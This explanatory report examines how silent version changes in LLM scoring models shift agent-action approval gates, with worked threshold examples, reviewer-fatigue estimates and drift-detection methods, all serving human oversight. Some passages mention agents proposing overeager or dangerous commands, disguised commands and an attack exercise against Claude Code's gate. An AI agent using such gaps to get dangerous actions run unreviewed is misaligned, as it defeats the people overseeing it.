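On 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 62% and Opus 5.5 favoured accepting 10%. The verdict changed from acceptance to rejection for 95 papers and from rejection to acceptance for none. On 60 papers, the share favoured for acceptance fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and again no paper changed from rejection to acceptance. Running the same model again on a smaller sample changed the verdict for at most five of about two dozen papers, with some changes in each direction.

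Describing the desired standard in the prompt did not make the models apply it. When Guo told them that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions and asked them to give only the top 30% a 3 or 4, Opus 4.6 still favoured accepting 92% of a smaller sample, while Opus 5.5 favoured accepting only 12%. A company that asks its scoring model to escalate about one command in ten should therefore check how many it escalates.

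Guo compared eleven pairs of consecutive generations in the Claude, Gemini and GPT families. Acceptance fell by between 25 and 71 percentage points in six of them and changed by no more than 12 points in the other five. Acceptance rose slightly from Opus 4.7 to 4.8, so versions did not become steadily stricter even within one family.

The two Opus versions still ranked papers in a similar order. Guo also asked each model to place every paper in a percentile of all submissions. On 57 papers, the acceptance rates of Opus 4.6 and 5.5 differed by 44 points, but their percentiles had a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.87 or above, so the order had also changed somewhat between versions. When each version selected its own top 30%, the two agreed on an average of 46.5 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when they used their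 raw ratings.

### Different readings of the same item

The equation uses the same z(x) for both versions, which assumes that they read an item identically and differ only in how they convert that reading into a number. Guo tested this by removing the scores and recommendations from the reviews and having a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rate the remaining critiques. Sol favoured acceptance for 35% to 38% of Opus 4.6's critiques and 1% of Opus 5.5's.

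Opus 5.5 therefore wrote more damaging critiques. After Guo had the critiques rewritten in neutral language, Opus 5.5's listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6's. Most of the extra weaknesses seem to be real, although another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checked them rather than a human expert. It found support in the reviewed papers for 83% of Opus 5.5's points and 87% of Opus 4.6's.

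Zhang and Yang found a similar pattern when a language model compared the old and new written reasons for the same proposal. Where the score moved by at least one point, the reasons had the same substance in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. Both studies suggest that a new version often responds to different features of an item. A correction that uses only the score can't recover that difference.

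### A test before deployment

Zhang and Yang propose that a company should identify the type of change before the new model makes any real decisions. Both versions score the same anchor set several times, which takes about 200 calls. The company then makes three checks in this order:

1. It looks for a loss of resolution. If more than half of the new version's scores have the same value, or the clean and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart, the company doesn't deploy the new version.
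2. It looks for a change of order, using Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree. If the old and new versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself on a repeat run, the company rescores its items with the new version or keeps the old one.
3. It looks for a change of origin. If the versions fall on different sides of the threshold for more than 10% of the anchors, the company recalibrates.

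The order of the checks matters because recalibration cannot help a model that gives every item the same score. Rescoring an approval gate would mean having the new model rate the labelled commands again, then repeating the threshold sweep.

The first check correctly identified Mistral 3.2 as unusable for scoring proposals. The share of identical scores was a more reliable sign than the separation between clean and flawed anchors, which was 0.24. That was close enough to the 0.30 limit that a different set of anchors would have hidden the problem about half the time.

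The second check is harder to use as written. All three open-weight pairs and the GPT pair failed it by Zhang and Yang's own figures. For the GPT snapshots, tau was 0.85 between versions and 0.89 and 0.92 within them. A company following the published order of checks would rescore its items and never reach recalibration. But the researchers applied only the resolution and origin checks to the GPT pair, and recommended recalibration. The second check has no margin for small differences, so it may require rescoring after almost every update. Rescoring would be an easy precaution for a gate with a few hundred labelled commands.

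The other limits concern the anchors and cut-offs:

- Zhang and Yang settled the cut-offs after seeing results from the three open-weight pairs. Only the GPT and DeepSeek pairs tested them on new data, and the researchers chose those pairs themselves.
- The anchors underestimated GPT-5.5's shift and overestimated Gemma's. A result close to a cut-off, such as GPT's 12.5%, needs a check on a larger set.
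- About 24 anchors were enough for healthy models, provided that they included both clean and flawed items. When the researchers drew eight at random, 62% of the draws lacked the mix needed to calculate the separation.

Recalibration can increase error when the anchors' scores span a narrow range. Gemma 3 scored every anchor between 6 and 8, which gave little information about how to convert lower scores. The straight line that best fitted the anchors multiplied the old score by 2.5 and subtracted 11.67, so an old score of 4 became about −1.7. Across the rest of the pool, the converted scores had a larger average error than the original scores. For Qwen, whose anchors covered most of the range, a straight line slightly reduced the average error, from 0.83 to 0.81 points. For both families, even a line fitted to the whole pool explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals'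 scores moved.

### Twelve models grading essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) studied language models with methods that examination boards use to check human markers. Twelve models graded 2,377 student essays, 977 in Portuguese and 1,400 in English. Nearly every model graded every essay at least three times. The main measure was severity, or how far a model's average score lies below the average human score. The Portuguese essays, practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, were scored from 0 to 1,000.

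The models' severity differed by up to 219 points on the Portuguese essays, from Llama 3.3, which scored 30 points above the human average, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 189 below it. Correlation with human scores, a common way to choose a grading model, hardly distinguished the twelve models, ranging only from 0.47 to 0.56. Correlation doesn't reflect severity, because a model can mark every essay down by 100 points without changing its correlation. Anyone who used correlation to choose a model for a fixed threshold would have missed the largest difference between the models.

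Five of the comparisons were between an earlier and a later model from the same company. The table shows the average shift on the Portuguese essays and the quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the human scores. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Version change | Shift in average score | Agreement with humans, old to new |
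|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | 45 points higher | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 133 points lower | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 19 points lower | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 125 points higher | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | 71 points lower | 0.38 to 0.38 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, even after correcting for multiple comparisons. The largest was equivalent to about 13 points on a 0–100 risk scale. If a school had graded one class with Sonnet 4.5 and an equally good class with Sonnet 4.6, the second class would have seemed much weaker.

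Agreement with humans clearly changed in four of the five cases, contradicting Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement stays the same. Agreement rose when the new version's average moved closer to the human average and fell when it moved further away. Llama's average went from 30 points above the human average to 40 below, about the same distance, and its agreement hardly changed. The correlations moved by no more than 0.03 in any case. Sonnet 4.6's correlation was slightly higher than Sonnet 4.5's, despite the drop of 133 points.

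So a company that monitored only correlation could have mistaken the switch to Sonnet 4.6 for a small improvement. A company that monitored kappa would have seen a problem, but not whether the new scores were too high or too low.

All the models ran on Amazon's Bedrock, some of them through aliases, so differences in serving software may have caused some of the shifts. Replies were limited to 100 tokens, which left the models no room to reason before giving a score.

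### A 20-essay monitor and anchored calibration

Sunkavalli then tested how few essays a monitor needs to detect a version change. The monitor compares each essay's old and new scores across a fixed set and tests whether the average difference could be due to chance. Because it compares each essay with itself, differences in quality between essays cancel out.

With 20 essays, this method had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four largest shifts, and it raised a false alarm about 5% of the time. Detecting the 19-point Opus shift took about 100 essays because the changes in individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points across the five pairs. With 20 essays, the average change is uncertain by roughly 10 to 23 points, which is enough to hide a 19-point shift. A company should choose how many essays to use based on the smallest shift that would change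 its decisions.

Sunkavalli corrected the scores using a set of human-graded essays as anchors. The simplest correction shifts all of a model's scores by its average error on the anchors. Without it, the typical error on other essays, averaged over the models, was 191 points. It fell to 167 points with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A straight-line correction with 100 anchors reduced it to 154. More anchors brought little further improvement because the remaining errors differed from essay to essay.

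The correction made more difference when scores were compared with a threshold. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed under human scoring but failed under Nova Lite. After the simple correction with 100 anchors, this share fell to 10%, but the share that Nova Lite wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%. The total share of wrong decisions fell from 57% to 26%, which Sunkavalli still considers too high for grading without human review.

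The correction worked better for comparing versions. When Sunkavalli calibrated Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately on 100 human-graded essays, the apparent 133-point decline shrank on average to almost nothing. A company calibrating once could expect to be within about 13 points 95% of the time. Scores for individual essays could still move up or down, so the correction mainly fixes a uniform shift in scores.

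The original study plan included none of these monitoring and calibration tests, but Sunkavalli applied each correction to essays not used to fit it. Each essay had only one set of human scores, taken from websites that mark practice essays, so some of the error attributed to the models may be the human marker's. The study cost about $460 in API calls, and a 20-item monitor would cost far less.

### Stable accuracy in choices between two answers

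In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found much less change between successive versions, but they measured something different. They tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of the MiniMax model, from M2 to M2.7, on four sets of human judgements. In three sets, the model chose the better of two answers, and in the fourth it assigned one of three grades.

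None of the nine comparisons between adjacent MiniMax releases showed a reliable change in accuracy, and the differences on the two-answer sets were at most 2.2 percentage points. The only robust gain was between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up, where accuracy on one set rose from 46% to 62%.

These results are consistent with the large shifts in the other studies. If a new version scores both answers in a pair lower by the same amount, it will still prefer the same one, so the test can't detect the shift. Many decisions can also change while accuracy changes only slightly, as happened with IBM's speech service. A company therefore learns little about whether its threshold still works from a provider's announcement that a new model judges answers just as accurately.

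### What is known about ratings of agent actions

Apart from the small test on Python programs, these studies concern proposals, papers, essays and pairs of answers. No published study appears to have compared the risk ratings that successive versions of one scoring model give the same agent actions, so the claim that these ratings also shift between versions is an inference.

The closest evidence compares different models rather than versions of the same model. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use third-party add-ons, had three models judge whether the agent did anything dangerous in the same set of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was consistently more permissive than GPT-5.1-codex-mini. It often treated a forbidden action as harmless because the attempt had failed, although its instructions counted attempts as dangerous. If two versions of one model differed in this way,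 the newer one might give low risk scores to a whole class of commands that the older one had stopped.

Alert thresholds and prompts can depend on the model. The American retailer Target uses a language model to score product recommendations from 1 to 10 and raises an alert when the score is low. Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, found that the best alert threshold was 3 for OpenAI's o3 and 2 for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also tried a prompt adjusted for o3 on the other two models. With GPT-5, the chance that a bad recommendation scored lower than a good one fell from 84% to 53%, barely better than guessing. A gate that keeps its tuned prompt after a model change could have a similar problem, which a new threshold would not fix.

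A company can also replace the acting model while keeping its scoring model. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) covers this case with 20 pairs of adjacent agent releases, most of them model upgrades. Its first hypothesis is that a fixed judge's verdicts depend on which agent did the work, even when the task and the correct verdict are the same. If so, a new acting model could change a gate's error rates by presenting its actions differently, as well as by proposing a different mix of actions.

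Evidence from essays and proposals is a poor guide to whether a new model version will score risk higher or lower. Sonnet 4.6 graded the Portuguese essays 13% of the scale lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, but it graded the English essays about 3% higher. Sunkavalli found, however, that severity on the English essays depended on the wording of the instructions. Zhang and Yang found that Mistral's scores collapsed on proposals but not on code. A company that wants to know how a new version rates shell commands has to test it on shell commands, with the prompt its gate uses.

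## What a shifted score does to a fixed threshold

A company that learns its scoring model now rates every command 8 points lower still doesn't know how many of its gate's decisions have changed. That depends on how many commands score close to the threshold, and how much the changes matter depends on how many of those commands are dangerous. No published study appears to have compared an agent gate's decisions before and after an unannounced update, so the size of the effect has to be calculated.

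### From a shift in scores to a change in decisions

Suppose an update lowers every score by δ points while the approval threshold stays at t. An action now scores below t if its old score was below t + δ, so the missed-danger rate changes from M(t) to M(t + δ) and the false-alarm rate changes from F(t) to F(t + δ).

These are the rates the company would get if it kept the old model and raised its threshold by δ. A silent 8-point drop in scores therefore has the same effect on a gate as an engineer raising the threshold in its code from 45 to 53.

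For a small shift, there is a simple approximation:

M(t + δ) − M(t) ≈ δ × (density of dangerous scores at t)

The density is the share of dangerous actions per point of the scale. Using the density of all scores instead gives the share of all actions that cross the threshold. A company can estimate the density of all scores from stored scores. If 40 of 1,000 actions scored at least 43 but less than 47, the density near 45 is about 1% per point, so a 2-point shift would change roughly 20 decisions.

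### A worked example

A hypothetical gate with a score threshold of 45 handles 1,000 actions a day, of which 50 are dangerous. The scores in each group follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12 for safe actions, and a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 15 for dangerous ones.

| Per day | All scores fall by 8 | No shift | All scores rise by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
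| Dangerous actions that run unreviewed | 10.6 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| False alarms | 9 | 45 | 151 |
| Total escalated | 49 | 91 | 199 |
| Dangerous share of escalated actions | 81% | 50% | 24% |

After the scores fall, the gate misses more than twice as many dangerous actions, while the reviewers' workload drops by almost half. The reviewers might welcome the change, since they see fewer actions and most of those are dangerous.

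Near the threshold, each point of the score contains about 0.5 dangerous and 7.9 safe actions a day, so the approximation gives about 8.4 changed decisions a day for a 1-point shift. The exact figures are 7.9 for a fall and 9.0 for a rise. For an 8-point shift, the approximation gives 67 changes in either direction, but the exact figures are 42 for a fall and 108 for a rise. The rise changes more decisions because it stops actions that used to score between 37 and 45, which include many more safe ones than the actions a fall releases, those that used to score between 45 and 53. For a shift of this size, a company should count its stored scores in the affected range.

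Whether the shift does harm also depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. If one missed danger is as bad as 14 false alarms, a threshold of 45 is close to the best choice for these scores. The total daily harm is then equivalent to 109 false alarms without a shift, 158 after the fall and 172 after the rise. If a missed danger is as bad as 50 false alarms, 45 was too high to begin with, and the rise would reduce the total from 273 to 228. So a shift can, by chance, improve a gate whose threshold was badly set.

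The order of the actions is the same in all three cases, so a randomly chosen dangerous action has a 98% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen safe one before and after the shift. A company that monitored only this figure would see no change. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) makes the same point about language models that score documents, noting that common measures of ranking quality use only the order of the scores and not the values that a threshold depends on.

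Because the order of the scores hasn't changed, lowering the threshold to 37 after the fall, or raising it to 53 after the rise, restores every decision exactly. This works even if the shift isn't the same size everywhere on the scale. If each new score is h(old score), where h is any strictly increasing function, then an action's old score was below t exactly when its new score is below h(t), so a threshold of h(t) restores the old decisions.

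This repair only works if the gate receives a number. If it receives only a verdict, the threshold is inside the model. Guo estimated such internal thresholds by having models rate conference papers and assign each paper a percentile. Claude Opus 4.6 gave favourable ratings to papers it placed above the 42nd percentile, while later Opus versions had thresholds between the 52nd and 58th. The two Gemini models had similar thresholds, at the 60th and 62nd percentiles, but the newer one placed the median paper at 56.5 instead of 75. A company that received only verdicts would see fewer acceptances from the newer models in both families. It could not tell whether the model's threshold had risen or its percentile estimates had fallen, and it would have no number to adjust.

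### Scores that cluster on round numbers

The curves in the example are unrealistically smooth, because language models tend to reuse a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings.

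The most common rating also differed between models. It was 95 for GPT-5.2, 90 for the two Llama 4 models, and 100 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave that rating 68% of the time. With a threshold of 95, GPT-5.2's most common rating would pass and Llama 4's would not. These were ratings of confidence in an answer, and nobody seems to have published the same analysis for risk ratings of agent actions.

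The habit can persist even when the scale gives no reason for it. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini graded answers on a variety of scales. On one that ran from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave exactly 7.0 in 58.5% of 2,284 evaluations. The paper also compared twelve scales with a scale from 0 to 5, using the same answers and criteria. After conversion to a common scale of 0 to 100, 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points. An engineer who changes only the scale in a scoring prompt should therefore expect to need a new threshold.

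When scores cluster, the number of changed decisions depends on whether a cluster crosses the threshold. Suppose 60 of the company's 1,000 daily actions score exactly 45, so the gate escalates them all. A new version scores half of them at 40 and leaves every other score unchanged. The average score falls by only 0.15 points, but 30 actions now run without review. With the smooth curves of the worked example, a uniform shift of 0.15 points would change the decision on only about one action. Setting the threshold at 43 instead of 45 wouldn't help, because 40 and 45 would still be on opposite sides of it.

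*POLAR* (2026) shows these steps in agent data. It describes a safety system that scores an agent's proposed plans using fixed rules, not a language model, with higher scores being better. The system admitted 979 plans at a threshold of 0.80, and their scores took only four values: 0.81, 0.855, 0.99 and 1. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would exclude 11% of these plans, and raising it to 0.86 would exclude 32%. The same plans would be excluded if the threshold stayed at 0.80 and every score fell by 0.05 or 0.06.

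### Decisions that no threshold can restore

A new threshold can't correct a change in how the actions rank by score. Suppose half of the 1,000 daily actions in the worked example are file commands and half are network requests. The two groups have the same distributions of scores, and each contains 25 dangerous actions. A new version of the scoring model rates the file commands 4 points higher and the network requests 8 points lower.

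The gate used to escalate about 45 actions from each group. It now escalates 67 file commands and 24 network requests. The total is still 91, but the decision has changed for about 43 actions, and the number of dangerous actions that run unreviewed has risen from 4.6 to 6.7, most of them network requests.

To restore its earlier decisions, the company would need a threshold of 49 for file commands and 37 for network requests. It could use both if it knew that the change divided the actions this way. A real update is unlikely to divide them so neatly, and the company may not have a label for the types of action affected.

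If a gate's scoring model gave 93% of commands the same score, as Mistral did with Zhang and Yang's proposals, the gate would escalate either at most 7% of commands or at least 93%. No threshold could restore the worked example's 9.1% escalation rate. Even if the company accepted a 7% rate, the gate would escalate few of the dangerous commands unless they happened to be among the 7% with other scores.

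### The share of changed decisions

Because the number of escalations can stay level while individual decisions change, a company also needs to compare the decisions one by one. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a measure for this as part of a framework for evaluating deployed language models:

D = the share of requests x for which g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)

Here g(x) is the outcome that a version of the system chooses for a request, such as answering it, declining to answer, escalating it or authorising an action. An approval gate has only two outcomes, so D has two parts. Let U be the share of actions that used to run and now go to a human, and V the share that used to go to a human and now run. Then:

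D = U + V

Change in the escalation rate = U − V

If every score moves in the same direction, either U or V is zero, and the escalation rate changes by D. In the worked example, the 8-point fall gives a D of 4.2%, and the escalation rate falls by 4.2 percentage points. In the example with file commands and network requests, D is 4.3%, but the escalation rate changes by less than 0.1 percentage points. At worst, the gate could replace all 91 of its daily escalations with 91 others, giving a D of 18% with no change in the rate.

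Zhang and Yang's data show how large D can be when the number of selected items is fixed. Between the two Gemma versions, 39% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Another proposal replaced each one that left, so the versions disagreed on about 23% of all proposals. For the Mistral versions, the same calculation gives 35%. Part of this disagreement is noise, since scoring the proposals again with the same version also changes the top group. A company should therefore calculate D between two runs of the old model before it blames an update.

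A deliberate change to a working agent gate also moved decisions in both directions. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the gate in Claude Code, then strengthened it mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. On a separate set of attacks, the new gate caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The old gate missed 12% of all the attacks, so 100 attacks would include about six new catches and two new misses. D would be 8%, while the miss rate would fall by only 4 points. The change was a clear improvement, but a company that relied on the gate to stop one of the newly missed attacks would be worse off.

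For this reason, Abbas and colleagues treat a D above zero as a prompt to inspect the affected requests, not as a failure in itself. Their conceptual paper doesn't test D in an experiment. They also note that D can't detect a change that leaves the type of outcome the same. In a gate, it would miss a rise in a command's score from 10 to 44, even though one more point would send that command to a human. D also gives equal weight to a new false alarm and a newly missed danger, so a company also needs to know which decisions changed.

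### Two models and 125 agent actions

The nearest data on actual agent actions come from Turan, who used 125 of them in June 2026. Under Turan's costs, the lowest-cost threshold was 10 with Claude Sonnet and 0 with Claude Haiku, which means escalating every action. If a company tuned its gate on Sonnet and kept the 10 after switching to Haiku, the gate would let some actions run that it should have escalated under those costs. Keeping the 0 after switching from Haiku to Sonnet would only send reviewers some actions they didn't need to see.

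Turan's costs make these thresholds sensitive to single actions. Of the 125 actions, 42 were labelled safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones that should never run. Escalating an action costs 1 if it is safe or should never run, and nothing if it needs approval, so escalating all 125 costs 73. If a threshold lets just one of the 31 worst actions run, that action costs 50 and escalating the other 30 costs 30, so the total is at least 80 even if the gate handles everything else perfectly. The best threshold can therefore never be higher than the lowest score given to any of those 31 actions. A difference in how the models scored one disguised command might explain the difference between thresholds of 0 and 10.

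The comparison is also between two models of different sizes rather than two versions of the same model, so it shows only that the best threshold can depend on the scoring model. In addition, all the labels are one author's judgements, and the majority of Turan's three simulated reviewers matched them only 74% of the time. Because the thresholds depend so heavily on 31 labels, another author's judgements might have produced different thresholds.

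### The cost of a stricter shift

In the worked example, a rise of 8 points seems to make the gate safer, because only 1.5 dangerous actions a day run without review. But it also gives the reviewers 199 actions to check instead of 91. Turan's simulation of reviewer fatigue offers a way to estimate what this costs. A reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

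where C is the number of reviews the person can do before getting tired. Up to that point, the reviewer catches every dangerous action. Each further review lowers the chance of catching one by 2 percentage points, until it reaches 20%.

The table applies this formula to the worked example, assuming that one reviewer handles all of a day's escalations and the dangerous ones are spread evenly through the day. It counts the dangerous actions that run, whether the gate let them through or a tired reviewer approved them.

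| Reviews before fatigue (C) | All scores fall by 8 | No shift | All scores rise by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10.6 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 4.6 | 17.0 |
| 25 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 31.6 |

If the reviewer can handle 100 actions, the rise in scores nearly quadruples the number of dangerous actions that run. If the reviewer can handle only 25, they are overloaded before the scores shift, and the fall in scores makes the company safer by reducing the load. So a company can't assume that a drift toward stricter scores is harmless.

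Turan's curve is an assumption, but a later study by Anthropic measured how people's performance changed over a session. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The share of these commands that testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even the early figure is below the 20% that Turan assumed for an exhausted reviewer.

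The testers may have been less careful than reviewers at the company would be, since they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic's study was also part of its case for replacing manual approval. In the worked example, half of the escalated actions are dangerous, which gives a reviewer more reason to pay attention than routine prompts do. If the scores shift in the stricter direction, the dangerous share falls to 24% and the reviewer has less reason to pay attention.

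### A new acting model with the same scoring model

When a company changes only its acting model, the mix of actions that reach the gate changes, and the best threshold can change with it.

The new acting model may propose dangerous actions more or less often. At the best threshold, the density of safe actions equals the density of dangerous ones multiplied by the cost ratio. In the worked example, with a ratio of 14:1, the best threshold is near 45. If the new model proposed only 10 dangerous actions a day instead of 50, the best threshold would rise to about 52, and if it proposed 150, the threshold would fall to about 40. A company that checked only its two error rates would miss this change because both rates would stay the same.

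The new model may also propose different kinds of dangerous actions. Suppose it still proposes 50 dangerous actions a day, but they look more like ordinary work, so their average score is 55 instead of 65. At a threshold of 45, the number that run unreviewed each day rises from 4.6 to 12.6. That is worse than the effect of the 8-point fall, yet total escalations drop only from 91 to 83, which could easily be mistaken for normal daily variation.

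The company can't fix this by moving its threshold, as it could after a uniform shift. To get back to 4.6 missed dangers, it would have to lower the threshold to 35, which would raise false alarms from 45 to 192 a day. The scores of dangerous and safe actions now overlap more, so the company has to accept either more missed dangers or more false alarms than before.

This risk applies to working gates because developers tune them on the mistakes of earlier agents. Anthropic tuned the gate in Claude Code to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because its internal model tests had produced examples of both. It collected the 52 real dangerous actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. If a new acting model makes different kinds of mistakes, the miss rate on those 52 actions may be a poor guide to how often the gate misses the new mistakes.

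A new acting model can also affect the scores of commands that haven't changed. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* found that an item's score can depend on the other items in the same prompt. If a gate saves money by scoring several commands in one prompt, the same deletion might receive a different score because the new acting model proposes it alongside different commands.

Guo's conference papers show how much the mix of items can matter when the scoring model stays the same. Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 28% of a sample from the 2026 conference (excluding papers it claimed to recognise) and 82% of a sample from the 2027 conference. All five models that reviewed both samples placed the 2027 papers higher, but only by 9 to 20 percentile points. Opus 4.6's acceptance rate rose so much because its internal threshold was low and the difference between the samples put many more papers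 above it.

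## Detecting a change that nobody announced

In the worked example, an 8-point fall in scores lets about six more dangerous actions run unreviewed each day, and the total grows until somebody notices. If the provider announces nothing, the company has to detect the change from data it collects itself. It can check the identifiers in API responses, measure the model's output on fixed test prompts, rescore a fixed set of actions, or track how many live actions its gate escalates.

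### Identifiers in API responses

A scoring model's response often includes the model's name, and some APIs add a code for the system that ran it. Microsoft's *reproducible output* describes one such code, `system_fingerprint`, as representing the model's backend configuration. Microsoft suggests watching it for changes that might explain why identical requests start to get different replies.

A new code gives the company a reason to check its scores, but it doesn't show what changed or whether any score moved, and it may mean very little. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a post on OpenAI's forum about GPT-3.5 models, a developer reports sending one model four requests and receiving one code three times and another code once. An alert for every new code would have gone off within those four requests. In *Lack of determinisim even with temp 0 and fixed seed*, another developer reports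 receiving no code. These are users' reports about old models, so a company should log a few hundred responses from its own scoring model to see whether the field contains anything and how many codes normally appear.

An unchanged identifier is weak evidence that nothing has changed. For example, the responses to the misrouted Claude requests of 2025 named the correct model. Identifiers are still worth storing, because storing them takes little effort and nobody can recover them later if they weren't saved, as Facchini found with the GPT-4.1 answers of 2025.

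### Log-probability tracking

Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to the likeliest next tokens. A small change in the model can move these numbers without changing the text of a reply. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on them that needs only one token of output:

1. The tester sends the prompt "x" and asks for a single token, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. Most APIs that support this return between 5 and 20.
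2. The tester sends the same request several times in each of two periods, because the numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed. The main experiments used ten requests per period.
3. For each candidate token, the tester averages the log probability within each period. If a reply's list omits a token, the method fills in the lowest value on that list.
4. The test statistic S is the average size of the difference between the two periods' averages.
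5. The tester shuffles all 20 replies into two random groups of ten, calculates S again, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the real one.

In symbols, with m candidate tokens and average log probabilities aᵢ and bᵢ in the two periods:

S = (1/m) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Suppose three tokens average −0.70, −1.20 and −2.50 in the first period and −0.72, −1.50 and −2.40 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.02, 0.30 and 0.10, so their mean, S, is 0.14. If only 4 of 1,000 shuffles produce an S of at least 0.14, the p-value is 0.004 and chance is an unlikely explanation.

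Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models to compare this method with two others. They trained some a little further, added random noise to the weights of others and deleted weights from the rest. The AUC in the table is the chance that a test statistic from an altered model exceeds one from an unaltered model, so 1 means perfect detection and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

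| Method | Test prompts | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark accuracy | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts with 50-token replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges of the top two AUCs overlap, so the clearest advantage over the algebra questions is the lower cost. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one round of prompts an hour. A test needs ten rounds from each period, so at that hourly rate, which costs $0.14 a year, the company would wait about ten hours to collect a new batch.

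Log-probability tracking was much more sensitive to some changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions reliably detected deletions only at about 6% and Model Equality Testing only at half. All three methods were poor at detecting LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that changes the weights very little.

The researchers also tracked 189 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each day's 24 replies with the previous day's and reported a suspected change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that a typical candidate's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

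Of these suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, where customers might expect a host to keep serving the same files. Most of the tracked endpoints belonged to companies that host open models, which explains part of the imbalance but probably not all. Fireworks had nine suspected changes on 14 endpoints in a combined 4.1 years of tracking, while OpenAI had none on 19 endpoints in 6.9 years. That is mildly reassuring for a company that rents its scoring model from OpenAI, though the strict rule would have missed many of the small changes the method can detect.

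No provider confirmed any of these changes. Chauvin and colleagues had asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. On one endpoint, the token names changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the host converted text into tokens.

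The main obstacle is access to log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. OpenAI offers them as an optional setting in its chat API, but its *Create chat completion* page warns that support for settings varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In September 2025, requests to GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter also began to require at least 16 tokens of output, which makes each test more expensive. OpenAI's own API did not impose that minimum.

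### Tests that need only text

Model Equality Testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin published in 2025, works with any API that returns text. The tester collects replies to the same prompts from two endpoints, or from one endpoint at two times, and counts the positions at which the replies don't match. If replies from different periods differ more than replies from the same period, the model has probably changed. Words carry less information than probabilities, so the method needs many replies, and it performed poorly in the comparison above, where it had only ten per prompt.

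A cheaper approach is to look for prompts where two tokens are nearly tied to be the model's next output. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls these border inputs. Even at temperature 0, repeated requests can return either token. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that only one of them appears.

The tester first sends very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then sends five of these prompts 50 times each to establish a baseline. Each later check takes only 15 requests, three per prompt, and measures how far the mix of answers has moved from the baseline. One prompt would be unreliable, because when two tokens are equally likely, three requests return the same token a quarter of the time. All five prompts would do so by chance about 0.1% of the time.

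On altered copies of nine open models, this test had an AUC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for an hourly check. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature 0, had an AUC of 0.88 and cost $67 a year. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which showed that the company had redirected an old Mistral model to a different one on 29 January 2026. Two others may have been similar replacements of a DeepSeek model.

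An approval gate may not be able to use this method. Anthropic's newer models and the API version it released in October 2026 reject a temperature of 0. Some models also reason before they answer, and on two endpoints the host hid that reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first token the model produced. Of the 131 inexpensive endpoints the researchers searched, 78% had at least one usable border input, but the search left out more expensive models, which a company might prefer for judging risk.

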